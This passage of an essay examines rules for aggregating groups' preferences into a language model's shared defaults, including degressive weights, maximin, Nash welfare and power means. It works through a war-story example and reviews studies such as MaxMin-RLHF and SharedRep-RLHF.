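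Somebody still has to estimate the stakes, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the estimates should come from a theory of justice. But such theories disagree about the same cases that divide users. A secular theory may treat a religious user's distress at a casual answer about Friday prayers as a minor irritation, while she may consider it an injury to the most important part of her life. If the company chooses between these descriptions, it settles much of the dispute before anyone votes.

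The company could ask users instead, but then they would have a reason to exaggerate. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that once the weights are fixed, voters do best by voting sincerely, just as under simple majority rule. But that doesn't prevent exaggeration when voters' own claims determine the weights. In the warning example, the majority would win if each member claimed to lose 0.7 points instead of 0.5, since 90 × 0.7 is 63. If all 100 users claimed the largest possible stake, the company would be back to weighting every vote equally.

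Shirali and colleagues estimate strength of preference from pairs of labels by the same annotator. This makes exaggeration harder, but an annotator who understood the method could still make a mild preference look strong by always answering consistently. Abstention is another rough signal of how much people care. Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe a 40% minority with high stakes that wins because enough of the indifferent majority doesn't vote. A company that relied on voluntary feedback might similarly give more weight to people who care more, but it would also give more weight to people with free time.

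In *Proportionality in its place*, Tanasoca would keep votes equal and have voters consider how much each option matters to everyone affected before they vote. For a company, this could mean asking annotators which default would be fairest to all users instead of which response they like best. Nobody would have to decide officially how much each group has at stake, but group C would depend on how well group A's members understood its situation and how much they cared.

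### Weights that grow more slowly than size

Another way to help small groups is to let a group's weight increase with its size, but less than proportionally. Such weights are called *degressive*, and the best-known version uses the square root of the group's size. In the war story, square-root weights give A 47% of the total, B 33% and C 19%. The weighted average for *p* falls to 6.06, while *q* averages 6.23. The company would therefore choose *q*, and C would get 3 points instead of none.

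In 1946, Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, proposed weighting each group by the square root of its size. His proposal was for institutions where the members of each group vote among themselves and a delegate then casts the group's whole weight for the winning side. He wanted every individual to have the same influence on the final result, whatever the size of their group.

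In a group with an odd number of members *n*, one person's vote is decisive only when the others split evenly. If each of the others votes as if by tossing a fair coin, the probability of an even split is

C(*n* − 1, (*n* − 1)/2) / 2^(*n* − 1) ≈ √(2/(π*n*)),

where C(*n* − 1, (*n* − 1)/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the *n* − 1 others. This is about 8% in a group of 101 people and 0.8% in a group of 10,001. A group that is a hundred times larger makes each member's vote decisive a tenth as often. To influence the final result, a member must be decisive within her group and her delegate must be decisive among the delegates. If a delegate's chance of being decisive is roughly proportional to the group's weight, everyone has equal influence when the weight is proportional to √*n*.

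Penrose's case for square-root weights depends heavily on the assumption that people vote as if by independent coin tosses. In *On Influence and Compromise in Two-Tier Voting Systems*, Grimmett (2018) instead supposes that everyone in a group of *n* people votes yes with the same probability, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Every possible number of yes votes among the other voters is then equally likely, so the chance of an even split is 1/*n*, and Penrose's reasoning leads to weights proportional to size. Real elections look more like this model than like coin tosses. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi tested the coin-toss assumption on American and European elections and rejected it, because the chance of a decisive vote fell roughly as 1/*n*. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (2015) extends the analysis to decisions with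 a range of options and also finds that square-root weights are fragile, because proportional weights soon become fairer if opinion is polarised between groups.

Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, reach a similar conclusion while pursuing a different goal, the highest total expected utility. They show that if preferences are independent across groups and equally intense, a delegate's weight should equal the group's expected surplus, meaning the number of members who agree with the delegate's vote minus the number who disagree. A group that splits 62% to 38%, for example, has a surplus equal to 24% of its population. They then suppose that each group consists of blocks whose members always agree, and that separate blocks form opinions independently. If all blocks are the same size, a larger group has more of them, opposing blocks partly cancel out, and the right weight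 grows roughly as the square root of the group's size. If every group has the same number of blocks, the right weight is proportional to size.

In the simplest example, two countries have one voter each, a third has three, and all five voters form their opinions independently. Proportional weights of 1, 1 and 3 let the third country decide everything, even when its own voters are split two to one and the other countries side with its minority. With weights of 1, 1 and 1.5, the two small countries can outvote it together, which raises total expected utility from 1.5 to 1.75.

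This makes square-root weights hard to justify in the war story. Everyone in each group wants the same thing, so each group is a single block, and Barberà and Jackson's result favours weights proportional to size. Penrose's argument also assumes that delegates vote on behalf of groups, but a company with individual preference data can count people directly. The case for square roots would be stronger if the groups were countries whose citizens disagreed about violence and the company had only each country's verdict. Even then, *The Perversity of Weighted Voting* argues that weighting delegates by the populations they represent violates two intuitive conditions: extra support should not hurt an option, and voting should not leave a person worse off than staying at home. If the company uses square-root weights for groups A, B and C anyway, it needs a separate reason to favour small groups.

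The European Parliament uses degressive weights. European Union law gives every member state at least 6 seats and none more than 96. Germany has roughly 150 times as many people as Malta but only 16 times as many seats. That is still more than the ratio of about 12 that weighting by the square root of population would give. Strict proportionality would leave Malta with about one of the 720 seats. Grimmett describes the method of allocating seats as somewhat ad hoc, and the countries have had to negotiate it, although they agree on what a member state is.

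### Splitting a group in two

Groups of users have no such settled boundaries. Somebody has to decide, perhaps with a clustering algorithm, whether people who like realistic war fiction form one group or several, and under degressive weights that decision affects the result. If the company split A into two groups of 30%, say readers of military history and readers of thrillers, it would switch back to *p* under square-root weighting, by 6.71 to 6.35, although nobody's preferences had changed. Small groups could also exploit this. If C could register as 13 equal groups, its combined weight would rise to 46% and the company would choose *s*, the story with no violence, which gives A nothing.

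Neither manoeuvre works under size-weighting, because each person's utility enters the total once and the averages stay the same however the company divides people into groups. Size-weighting also limits a very small group's influence. On a scale from 0 to 10, a group with 1% of the users can contribute at most 0.1 points to the difference between two defaults, so it can decide the outcome only when the two are nearly tied among everyone else. If a new group joined the audience for the war story and gave *q* a 10 and *p* a 0, it would have to make up nearly 6% of all users to overturn *p*.

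## Why should the worst-off group come first?

Under size-weighting, group C gets nothing from the war story and is too small to change the result. *Maximin* instead picks the option whose worst-off group does best. The lowest utility any group gets is 0 under *p*, 3 under *q*, 5 under *r* and 0 under *s*, so maximin picks *r*, the version that describes only the aftermath of the fighting. C's utility rises from 0 to 5, and A's drops from 10 to 5.

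Maximin doesn't favour small groups as such. C would do best under *s*, but A, with 60% of the users, would be the worst-off group, so maximin rules *s* out.

Maximin ranks *p* and *s* equally because each leaves some group with a utility of 0. *Leximin* breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off groups, then the third-worst-off, and so on. The second-lowest utility is 4 under *p* and 3 under *s*, so leximin ranks *p* higher. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) credits the definition to Sen, who framed it in connection with John Rawls's theory of justice.

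### Rawls's argument

Rawls imagined people agreeing on the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents or religion. Harsanyi's observer has an equal chance of being anyone, but Rawls gave his parties no probabilities to work with. Each acts as a trustee for a citizen about whom it knows nothing in particular. Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, lists three conditions under which it makes sense for the parties to judge each set of principles by its worst outcome:

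1. They have no reliable basis for estimating how likely the various outcomes are.
2. One set of principles guarantees a level that is already quite satisfactory, so they care little about getting more.
3. The worst outcomes under the other principles are far below that level, and intolerable.

Rawls rested most of his case on the second and third. If the parties chose to maximise average utility, a majority might gain enough from restricting a small religion to justify the restriction. A trustee can't take that risk, because the citizen it represents may belong to the small religion. The agreement is also permanent, and the parties can't honestly promise to accept principles they would find unbearable if things went badly for them.

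This argument mainly supports equal basic liberties. For income and wealth, Rawls proposed the *difference principle*, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. The principle resembles maximin applied to money. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insisted that maximin as a standard of fairness is very different from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. By 2001 he based the difference principle on reciprocity, the idea that the better-off should gain only in ways that also help the worse-off, and admitted that the case for it was less conclusive than the case for the liberties.

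The disagreement with Harsanyi is therefore only partly about how to handle uncertainty. *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler, 2018) traces it to different moral ideals, with Harsanyi's equal chances expressing impersonality and Rawls's refusal to use probabilities expressing autonomy and reciprocity.

### Does the argument reach a model's defaults?

Rawls meant his principles for the *basic structure* of a society, its main political, social and economic institutions. He did not apply them directly to families, friendships or associations. The principles distribute *primary goods*, which include rights, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. The figures in the war story measure only how far people's preferences are satisfied, which Rawls deliberately left out. A user who finds a story too gory for her taste therefore has no complaint under the difference principle.

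The three conditions don't fit the war story well either. The company can count its users, so it knows that a randomly chosen user has a 10% chance of belonging to C. The guaranteed level, 5 out of 10, is mediocre. A 0 may mean real distress for someone who has lived through a war, but she can stop reading and ask for a different story, whereas a believer can't opt out of her government's restrictions on her religion.

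Some defaults come closer to what Rawls had in mind. If millions of people rely on one model for legal or medical information, a default that gives speakers of a minority dialect worse answers affects their opportunities. Rawls allowed race and gender to define a relevant point of view when institutions use them as grounds for unequal rights or opportunities, and his reasoning plausibly extends to this case. The question about Friday prayers is harder, because a dismissive answer may offend a believer but doesn't take away her freedom to practise her religion.

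*Justice After Identity* (2026), which applies Rawls to language models, bases its approach to alignment on another part of his theory, *reflective equilibrium*, the process of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. The paper treats people's preferences as evidence about how a model should behave, but not as the final standard. A company that took this view might protect C without using maximin, by deciding that some preferences deserve more protection than others.

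### Priority without equality

A more general reason for helping C is that its members are doing badly. *Equality or priority* (Parfit, 1991) examines this kind of reasoning, starting with Thomas Nagel's case of a parent who must choose between a larger benefit for one child and a smaller benefit for another who is worse off. Nagel thought helping the second child was more urgent, though other considerations could outweigh that urgency. One possible reason is that inequality is bad in itself. Prioritarians would point only to how badly off the second child is, not to the gap between the two.

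The difference shows when the only way to make people equal is to make some worse off. Suppose the company adds a fifth default, under which the model refuses to write about war and every group gets 2 points. Every group would prefer *q*, which gives them 7, 7 and 3. But anyone who thinks inequality bad in itself must say that the refusal is better in one respect, although better for nobody. This is the *levelling-down objection*, and Parfit thought it fatal to that form of egalitarianism. Prioritarians avoid it because they see no value in a change that benefits no one.

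Egalitarians can answer that equality is only one of their values and that they would never choose the refusal. This did not satisfy Parfit (2012), who thought a moral theory should also be right about which facts make an outcome better. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that egalitarians can resist the objection without giving up or seriously revising their view.

For a company, the practical danger is a rule that would choose the refusal. Maximin wouldn't, since the worst-off group gets 3 from *q* and 5 from *r*, but only 2 from the refusal. But *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) lists a formula that could. It takes average utility and subtracts λ times the variance of utilities, where λ sets how heavily inequality counts. The average for *q* is 6.6 and the variance is 1.44, so with λ at 4 its score is 0.84. The refusal scores 2, because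 its variance is zero. The formula therefore ranks the refusal above *q*, a story that every group prefers.

### From the sum to the minimum

Priority for the badly off comes in degrees, and the *power mean* puts them on a single scale. If group *i* has a share *w*ᵢ of the users and gets utility *u*ᵢ, the power mean is

*M*ₜ = (*w*₁*u*₁ᵗ + *w*₂*u*₂ᵗ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙᵗ)^(1/*t*).

At *t* = 1, this is the size-weighted average. As *t* approaches zero, it becomes a weighted product,

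*u*₁^*w*₁ × *u*₂^*w*₂ × … × *u*ₙ^*w*ₙ,

which is called *Nash welfare*, after the mathematician John Nash. As *t* falls towards minus infinity, the power mean approaches the lowest utility, and the rule becomes maximin. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) cites a set of axioms that only this family of formulas satisfies. A company that knows only how users rank the options can also use the scale, if it has a view about how utilities are likely to be distributed. *Optimal Voting* (2026) shows that the best choice on average is then the option with the highest expected power mean given the rankings.

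In the war story, *q* has the highest Nash welfare, at 7^0.6 × 7^0.3 × 3^0.1, or about 6.43. The score for *r* is 5.28, and *p* and *s* score zero because each leaves a group with nothing. Even if *p* gave C 1 point instead of none, it would score 6.03 and still lose to *q*. But zeros can cause trouble in other cases, because an option's Nash welfare is zero if even one user in a billion gets exactly 0 from it.

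*p* ranks first when *t* is above about 0.61, *q* when *t* is between about −3.4 and 0.61, and *r* when *t* is below about −3.4. At *t* = 0.61, a small gain for someone who has 3 points counts 1.4 times as much as the same gain for someone who has 7. It counts 2.3 times as much under Nash welfare and about 40 times as much at *t* = −3.4. So a modest concern for the badly off is enough to reject *p*, but choosing *r* over *q* requires an extreme one.

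### Any loss for the smallest gain

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objected that maximin gives the worst-off person absolute priority, however little she gains and however much everyone else loses. In one of his examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. Under maximin, the doctor must treat the cancer patient because he is worse off, though the drug would do the other patient far more good.

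A similar case is easy to construct for defaults. Suppose the company found a version of the war story that gave A and B 10 points each and C 4.9. Under maximin, the company would still choose *r*, which gives A 5, B 6 and C 5. For every 100 users, A and B would lose a total of 420 points and C would gain one.

Harsanyi also argued that maximin is a bad guide to personal decisions, because someone who always avoided the worst possible outcome could never cross a street. Rawls agreed that using the rule this way would be irrational, and said he had recommended it only for the very unusual choice behind the veil of ignorance.

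Rawls replied to the antibiotic example that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and doesn't tell doctors how to treat patients. Harsanyi, who quotes this reply, thought it a poor defence because a whole society must also decide whether to spend its medical budget on the patients who would benefit most or on the sickest. He asked how many people a situation must involve before a different morality applies to it.

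Rawls later gave a better answer. He argued that in a society with equal liberties and fair opportunities, huge gains for one group are very unlikely to depend on tiny losses for another. Competition among many well-trained people limits what the better-off can earn, and if they still stand to gain a lot, the state can tax part of the gain and give it to those who lose.

That is plausible for income, but a company setting a default can't make comparable transfers, such as giving C some of A's enjoyment of realistic fiction. The closest it can come is a setting that lets C's members turn violence off permanently, which helps only those who know about it. So Harsanyi's objection is stronger against maximin for defaults than against the theory he was criticising. He did accept maximin as a useful approximation in some practical problems, such as designing income taxes, where it often gives results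 close to those of the utilitarian sum.

### Ten people against a billion

An even more serious problem for a shared default is that maximin needs a list of groups, and its result depends on which groups are listed. The table applies maximin to the same war stories with users grouped in four different ways. A combined group's utility is the average of its members' utilities.

| Groups | Worst-off group's utility from *p*, *q*, *r*, *s* | Maximin picks |
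|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0, 3, 5, 0 | *r* |
| A, and B with C | 3, 6, 5, 0 | *q* |
| Countries, each with the same mix of A, B and C | 7.2, 6.6, 5.3, 1.9 | *p* |
| A, B, C and ten other people | 0, 3, 1, 0 | *q* |

In the second row, the company treats everyone who dislikes gore as one group, so B's contentment offsets C's distress in the group's average. In the third, it groups people by nationality, which has nothing to do with their taste in fiction. Every country then has the same average, so maximin gives the same result as size-weighting and does not help C, even though it is meant to protect the worst-off.

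The fourth row adds ten people who think a war story without fighting is dishonest. They get 8 points from *p*, 6 from *q*, 1 from *r* and 0 from *s*. If the model has a billion users, these ten change the default for all of them, because the minimum doesn't depend on group size.

Power means take a group's size into account except at the very end of the scale. If C had only ten members among a billion users, *r* would not overtake *q* until *t* fell to about −35. At that setting, a small gain for someone with 3 points counts more than ten trillion times as much as the same gain for someone with 7.

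Maximin can't be manipulated by splitting a group into identical parts, as square-root weights can. Splitting A into two or C into 13 changes nothing, because each part has the same utilities as the original group. But real groups are not uniform, and a company that keeps looking will find subgroups that do worse than their group's average. If it goes all the way down to individuals, every default probably leaves somebody with 0, and maximin can't choose between them. Leximin would then pick the default with the fewest people at 0, so it would count people, but only those who are worst off.

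Rawls avoided much of this by defining the least advantaged by income and wealth rather than by name. In one of his examples, India in 1800 has three possible constitutions. Indians and the British each get 100 under the first. Indians get 120 and the British 110 under the second, and Indians get 115 and the British 140 under the third. The difference principle favors the third because its lowest figure, 115, is higher than the lowest figure in either of the others, even though Indians would do better under the second. In his view, the principle protects whoever is worst off under an arrangement, whether Indian or British. The company has nothing like income to sort its users by. It could rank them by how well the model serves them, but to compare averages it must first decide which users to average together.

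Finding small groups also takes a lot of data. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a training method with a separate guarantee for every group on a list. The groups may overlap, but the developer must fix the list beforehand, and halving the smallest group's share of users roughly doubles the number of comparisons needed. A company that sampled users at random would need about ten billion comparisons to get 100 from a group of ten people in a billion.

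### What has to be comparable

The size-weighted sum compares differences in utility across groups, such as whether A's gain from one default is larger than C's loss, while maximin compares levels of utility, such as whether C under one default is worse off than A under another.

Suppose the company adds 4 to all of C's utilities, so that C gets 4 from *p*, 7 from *q*, 9 from *r* and 14 from *s*. C's members still rank the defaults in the same order and by the same margins. Every default's weighted average rises by 0.4, with *p*'s going from 7.2 to 7.6, so the sum still picks *p*. But maximin moves from *r* to *q*, because the lowest utility is now 7 under *q* and 5 under *r*. C looks better off, so A's loss under *r* now matters more.

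d'Aspremont and Gevers showed how much of the disagreement comes down to this. They derived the utilitarian sum and leximin from sets of axioms that both rules can share, apart from the one about comparability. Among the shared axioms are that an option is better if it benefits someone and harms nobody, and that people's names don't matter. If a rule must ignore constants added to individual people's utilities, the result is the sum. If it may use only the order of levels, the result is leximin.

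They also proved that, under their axioms, a rule that uses only levels must either always favor the worse-off person or always favor the better-off person when two people disagree about two options. This applies when the same person is worse off under both options and nobody else is affected. Harsanyi's examples follow from this result, because such a rule can't take into account that one person's gain is tiny and the other's loss is huge.

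Annotators' comparisons contain no information about utility levels. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, so adding 4 to all of C's utilities wouldn't change the expected labels. Even a developer who identified every type of annotator from repeated comparisons would know each type's rewards only up to an added constant. To use maximin, the company must get the levels from another source, such as asking people to rate how well each story serves them, and must assume that a 5 means the same in every group.

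*Minimax regret* avoids the problem of levels. It measures each group's loss under an option against that group's own best option, then picks the option whose largest loss is smallest. The largest loss is 10 points under *p*, 7 under *q*, 5 under *r* and 10 under *s*, so the rule picks *r*. Adding 4 to C's utilities leaves every loss unchanged, because C's best option rises as much as the others. But the rule still needs a common scale. If the company multiplied C's utilities by four, C would lose 20 points under *r*, and minimax regret would pick *s*.

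The table shows what each rule picks after different changes to the figures.

| Rule | Original figures | Add 4 to C's | Multiply C's by 4 | Take everyone's square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size-weighted sum | *p* | *p* | *q* | *q* |
| Size-weighted Nash welfare | *q* | *q* | *q* | *q* |
| Maximin | *r* | *q* | *q* | *r* |
| Minimax regret | *r* | *r* | *s* | *r* |

Nash welfare picks *q* every time. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that rescaling one party's utilities never changes Nash welfare's choice. However, moving the zero point of those utilities can change it. After the company adds 4 to C's utilities, *q* beats *p* by only 7.00 to 6.93, and if it added 6, *p* would win.

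Brodkey and colleagues use a method related to minimax regret, but they divide the utility of a group's best option by the utility it actually gets, rather than subtracting. On the original figures, the worst ratio is 2 under *r* and 3.3 under *q*. This ratio doesn't depend on the group's scale, but it does depend on its zero point, and adding 4 to C's utilities would make *q* and *r* tie. To connect utilities with annotators' choices, the study also assumes that everyone's choices follow their utilities equally closely. If C's annotators were just more careful than the others, the method would wrongly count their consistency as strength of feeling.

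Another weakness of minimax regret is that it depends on options that nobody chooses. If the company dropped *s* from the list, C's best remaining option would be *r*, and C would lose only 2 points under *q*. The largest loss would then be 3 under *q* and 5 under *r*, so minimax regret would switch to *q* even though no one's utilities had changed. Maximin would still pick *r*.

A company could try to make the groups' utilities comparable by stretching each group's range to run from 0 to 10. A and C already use the full range, but B's utilities run only from 3 to 7. Stretching changes them to 2.5 for *p*, 10 for *q*, 7.5 for *r* and 0 for *s*. The option with the highest size-weighted sum is then *q*, with 7.5, instead of *p*, with 6.75. But this treats B's members as though they cared as much about violence in fiction as people who have lived through a war, when their narrow range may mean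 that they don't mind much either way.

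## What happens when models are trained for the worst-off group?

Chakraborty and colleagues showed that pooled reward models fail minorities. As a remedy, they tested keeping the groups' rewards separate and training the language model for whichever group it was serving worst.

### How maximin training works

The method, MaxMin-RLHF, first has to find the groups. The developer decides how many there are and gives each one its own reward model. A procedure called expectation-maximisation then alternates between two steps:

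1. Assign each annotator to the group whose reward model makes her recorded choices most probable.
2. Refit each reward model to the comparisons from the annotators now assigned to it.

Suppose the rewards equal the utilities in the war story, and an annotator has preferred *q* to *p* and *r* to *s*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a member of B would make both choices with probability 0.91, a member of A with probability 0.05 and a member of C with probability 0.01, so the first step assigns her to B. The steps repeat until no annotator changes group. If the developer had asked for only two groups, two of the three would have had to share a reward model.

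The second stage trains the language model. It measures the average reward that each group gets from the current model, picks the group with the lowest average, updates the model towards that group's reward, and measures again. The objective is

max over *π* of min over *u* of { E[*r*ᵤ(*x*, *y*)] − *β* KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀) },

where *x* is a prompt, *y* is the model's response, *r*ᵤ is the reward of group *u*, and KL measures how far the model *π* has drifted from the starting model *π*₀.

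Training maximizes the lowest group's average score across all prompts, so it applies maximin to the policy as a whole rather than to each answer. Good answers on other topics can therefore offset bad answers about a group's religion in that group's average.

Each average also covers the different answers the model might give to the same prompt. If the starting model is equally likely to write any of the four war stories, the best model under this objective writes *p* about 19% of the time, *q* 25%, *r* 27% and *s* 29%. Every group then averages 5 points. The worst-off group would also get 5 if the model always wrote *r*, but the mix is closer to the starting model, so its penalty is smaller. Compared with always writing *r*, the mix gives C's members the fully detailed version almost one time in five and lowers B's average from 6 points to 5, with no gain for any group.

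### Who counts as worst off?

Comparisons determine a group's rewards only up to an added constant, so the developer needs another way to decide which group has the lowest average reward. Chakraborty and colleagues don't state how they normalised the rewards. Without normalisation, the choice of group to train for could depend on arbitrary details of how the reward models were fitted.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), an early alternative, works without a separate reward model. Brodkey and colleagues cite it among methods that adapt models to groups. Some of these methods minimise the largest training loss of any group. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a group's choices, so zero means perfect prediction for every group. But a group can be hard to predict without being badly served. If a group's annotators chose by tossing a coin, their average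 loss could never fall below about 0.69, and training might concentrate on that group without being able to help it.

### The first test on a larger model

Chakraborty and colleagues tested maximin on Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 stood in for the annotators, following one of two opposing instructions, for example to prefer friendly and funny answers or unfriendly ones. It also compared each trained model's answers to 50 test prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's answers, with the majority's figure first and the minority's second. Each pooled model used a single reward model, trained on either ten majority users for each minority user or equal numbers of both.

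| Majority / minority preference | Pooled, 10:1 | Pooled, 1:1 | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly and funny / unfriendly | 56.0% / 45.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Concise / fully informative | 54.0% / 46.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% |
| For a schoolchild / for a PhD student | 55.1% / 45.1% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 57.5% / 60.0% |

Maximin was best for the minority in all three cases, but much of the improvement came from balancing the data. In the first row, balancing raised the minority's win rate by 7.6 percentage points, and maximin added another 2.9. The second row is similar, while in the third, balancing accounted for just under half of the gain. A company could therefore get much of the benefit by recruiting more annotators from small groups, without changing its training method.

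The maximin model also appears to have learned from 30 users in each group. If so, the fair comparison is with the 1:1 column, and the experiment doesn't show how maximin performs when one group supplies very little data.

Surprisingly, the majority lost nothing even though the instructions were opposites. This is probably because both groups' win rates are measured against the original model. A model that has become better at answering questions in general can beat the original for both groups, so the preferences were largely compatible in practice. In the earlier film-review experiment, they were compatible by design, and maximin training produced reviews that were both positive and short. Neither experiment shows how much the majority gave up compared with a model trained for it alone.

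The differences are also small for a test of 50 prompts. Each prompt is worth 2 percentage points, and the standard error of a single win rate is about 7 points. In the first row, balanced data and maximin differ by only one or two prompts. Maximin's lead in all three rows is stronger evidence, although GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the answers.

### When the worst-off group is also small

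Maximin gives a small group as much protection as a large one, but a small group supplies fewer comparisons from which to learn its preferences. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) shows that when a group has its own reward model, the bound on that model's error shrinks with the square root of the group's number of comparisons. A group that supplies 1% of the data therefore has a bound about ten times as large as if it supplied all the data. In a rerun of the film-review experiment, maximin came close to treating the groups equally only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data.

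Their alternative uses all the annotators' comparisons to train a layer of the reward model that every group shares. This layer picks out features such as correctness or brevity, and each group has its own weights on those features. The weights still depend on the group's own comparisons, but there are far fewer weights to learn. The language model is trained for the worst-off group as before.

One test used grade-school math problems and a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority wanted them short and the minority wanted the reasoning explained step by step. The table shows how often each model's answers scored higher with the minority than a reference model's answers did. The reference model was trained with maximin, using the groups' true scores instead of learned ones.

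| Minority's share of the data | Plain maximin | With the shared layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The gain of up to 20% that Mukherjee and colleagues advertise is the gap of 20 percentage points in the 5% row. Plain maximin is meant to protect the minority, but it failed badly there, presumably because the minority's reward model was wrong. On scales that run roughly from 0 to 1, the minority's average score was 0.14 and the majority's was 0.69, the lowest and highest that plain maximin gave either group on this task.

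When the minority made up 15% or more of the data, plain maximin served it better than the version with a shared layer. Once a group has enough data, a shared layer may blur what is distinctive about it. But the figures are erratic. Plain maximin did better when the minority made up 1% of the data than when it made up 5%, which a shortage of data can't explain, so chance differences between training runs may be large. In a second test, on film reviews, the shared layer helped at every share from 1% to 20%. At 1%, it raised the minority's average score from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the reference model.

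In their theory, Mukherjee and colleagues write each reward as a weighted sum of features with no constant term. They then equate the worst-off group, the one with the lowest average reward, with the group whose own ideal model would spread its answers most evenly. These can be different groups, because adding a constant to all of a group's rewards can change whether its average is the lowest but never changes that spread. In the war story, the group with the most even spread would be B, whose members care least about which version they get.

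A further experiment, on conversations with an assistant, shows that this matters in practice. The minority cared only about helpfulness, while the majority's score was 30% helpfulness and 70% harmlessness, both measured by existing reward models. When the minority supplied 1% of the data, plain maximin gave the majority an average of −0.12 and the minority −0.04, so the majority seemed worse off. But the zero points of those reward models are arbitrary. Adding one point to every harmlessness score would raise the majority's average to 0.58 and make the minority the worst-off group, without changing anyone's preferences.

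### Changing only the rule

MaxMin-RLHF differs from ordinary training by giving each group its own reward model and training for the group with the lowest reward. A company could adopt separate reward models and still maximise the size-weighted average of their rewards. Neither Chakraborty and colleagues nor Mukherjee and colleagues tested that combination, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit comes from training for the lowest-reward group. Two other studies kept the source of the groups' scores the same and varied the rule for combining them. Neither found that taking the minimum was the best rule for the worst-off group.

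Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, treated countries as groups. They trained a version of Google's small Gemma model on multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, either to predict how people would answer or to rank the options. The training was *federated*, meaning that each group kept its data to itself. Each country scored the model's answers locally and sent only the scores to a central server, which combined them by taking the minimum, the maximum or the average. They also tested an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries the model has served poorly so far.

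A country's score depends on how closely the model's answer matches the answers predicted for that country. A perfect match gets the same score for every country, which puts them on a common scale, but equal mismatches count as equally serious whatever the question. The average counts each country once, regardless of population. Two of the measures are distances, where lower is better, so if the server applied the formulas as printed, its "minimum" on those measures would be the score of the best-served country.

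On the prediction task, the adaptive rule scored about 0.90 to 0.95 on average and 0.89 to 0.94 for the worst-served country, so there was almost no gap left for any rule to close. Ranking the options was harder. In one comparison, the minimum rule reproduced the worst-served country's full ranking about 28% of the time and the adaptive rule about 31%. Srewa and colleagues conclude that the adaptive rule gives the best balance, but acknowledge that survey data may make it relatively easy to satisfy different countries at once.

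The earlier study found no reliable difference between the aggregation rules it compared. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked small groups of people in the UK for written opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A model with 70 billion parameters read the opinions and drafted 16 statements that the group might agree on. A reward model then predicted how strongly each participant would agree with each draft, and an aggregation rule used these scores to pick the winner. The researchers compared rules based on the average score, the product of the scores (Nash welfare) and the minimum score, which they called Rawlsian.

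When participants rated the statements, the one chosen by the average did not have the highest average agreement, and the one chosen by the minimum did not please the strongest dissenter most. In the only comparison statistically distinguishable from chance, the strongest dissenter agreed more with the statement chosen by the average than with the one chosen by the minimum, which is the opposite of what the rules were intended to do.

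Bakker and colleagues suggest that using the minimum added little because the average already favoured statements that dissenters could accept. In their main experiments, statements chosen by the average did better than those from simpler methods, even with the least satisfied participant. The 16 drafts probably didn't differ much either, since one model wrote them all after reading the same opinions. The model could also write compromises, such as keeping speed limits as they are but enforcing them more strictly, while a choice between a gory story and a restrained one doesn't allow a compromise.

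Another explanation is the reward model, which was trained on pairs of statements rated by the same person and so had no direct evidence about whether one participant was more satisfied than another. Bakker and colleagues assumed that its scores were comparable across people. If one person's scores are all too high or too low by the same amount, the ranking of statements by minimum score can change, while the ranking by average score does not. The minimum also depends on the prediction for a single person, so an error in that prediction can decide the result, whereas errors partly cancel in an average of four or five people.

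For these groups, having their opinions included in the model's instructions made a clearer difference than the rule used to combine the scores. When the researchers left some participants' opinions out, those participants' agreement was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale than that of participants whose opinions were included.

### Giving different groups different answers

Brodkey and colleagues avoid some of the conflict by giving up the single shared default. Their method keeps a separate mix of answers for each group on a list, and a user who belongs to several groups gets a weighted blend of those groups' mixes. Each new comparison updates the mix of every group the annotator belongs to.

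Their ratio divides a group's best utility by its actual utility, so a value of 1 means the group does as well as it would under its own best fixed mix. They prove that the ratio approaches 1 as data accumulates if nearly all members of the group share a favourite answer and the model is allowed to give it every time, even if other groups want something different.

In one experiment, 3,369 people had rated four coffees, and the method learned from one simulated comparison per person. The researchers checked six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. The worst group's ratio averaged 1.08 with the method, 1.12 when the four coffees were served at random, and 1.28 when Nash learning chose a single mix for everyone. Training for the whole population raised average welfare but left several groups worse off than random serving would have.

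Random selection did much worse in a second experiment, where Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 kinds of reader and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The worst group's ratio was 1.74 with random selection, 1.36 with Nash learning and 1.07 with group-specific mixes. Two of the six explanations were wrong, and random selection chose one of them a third of the time.

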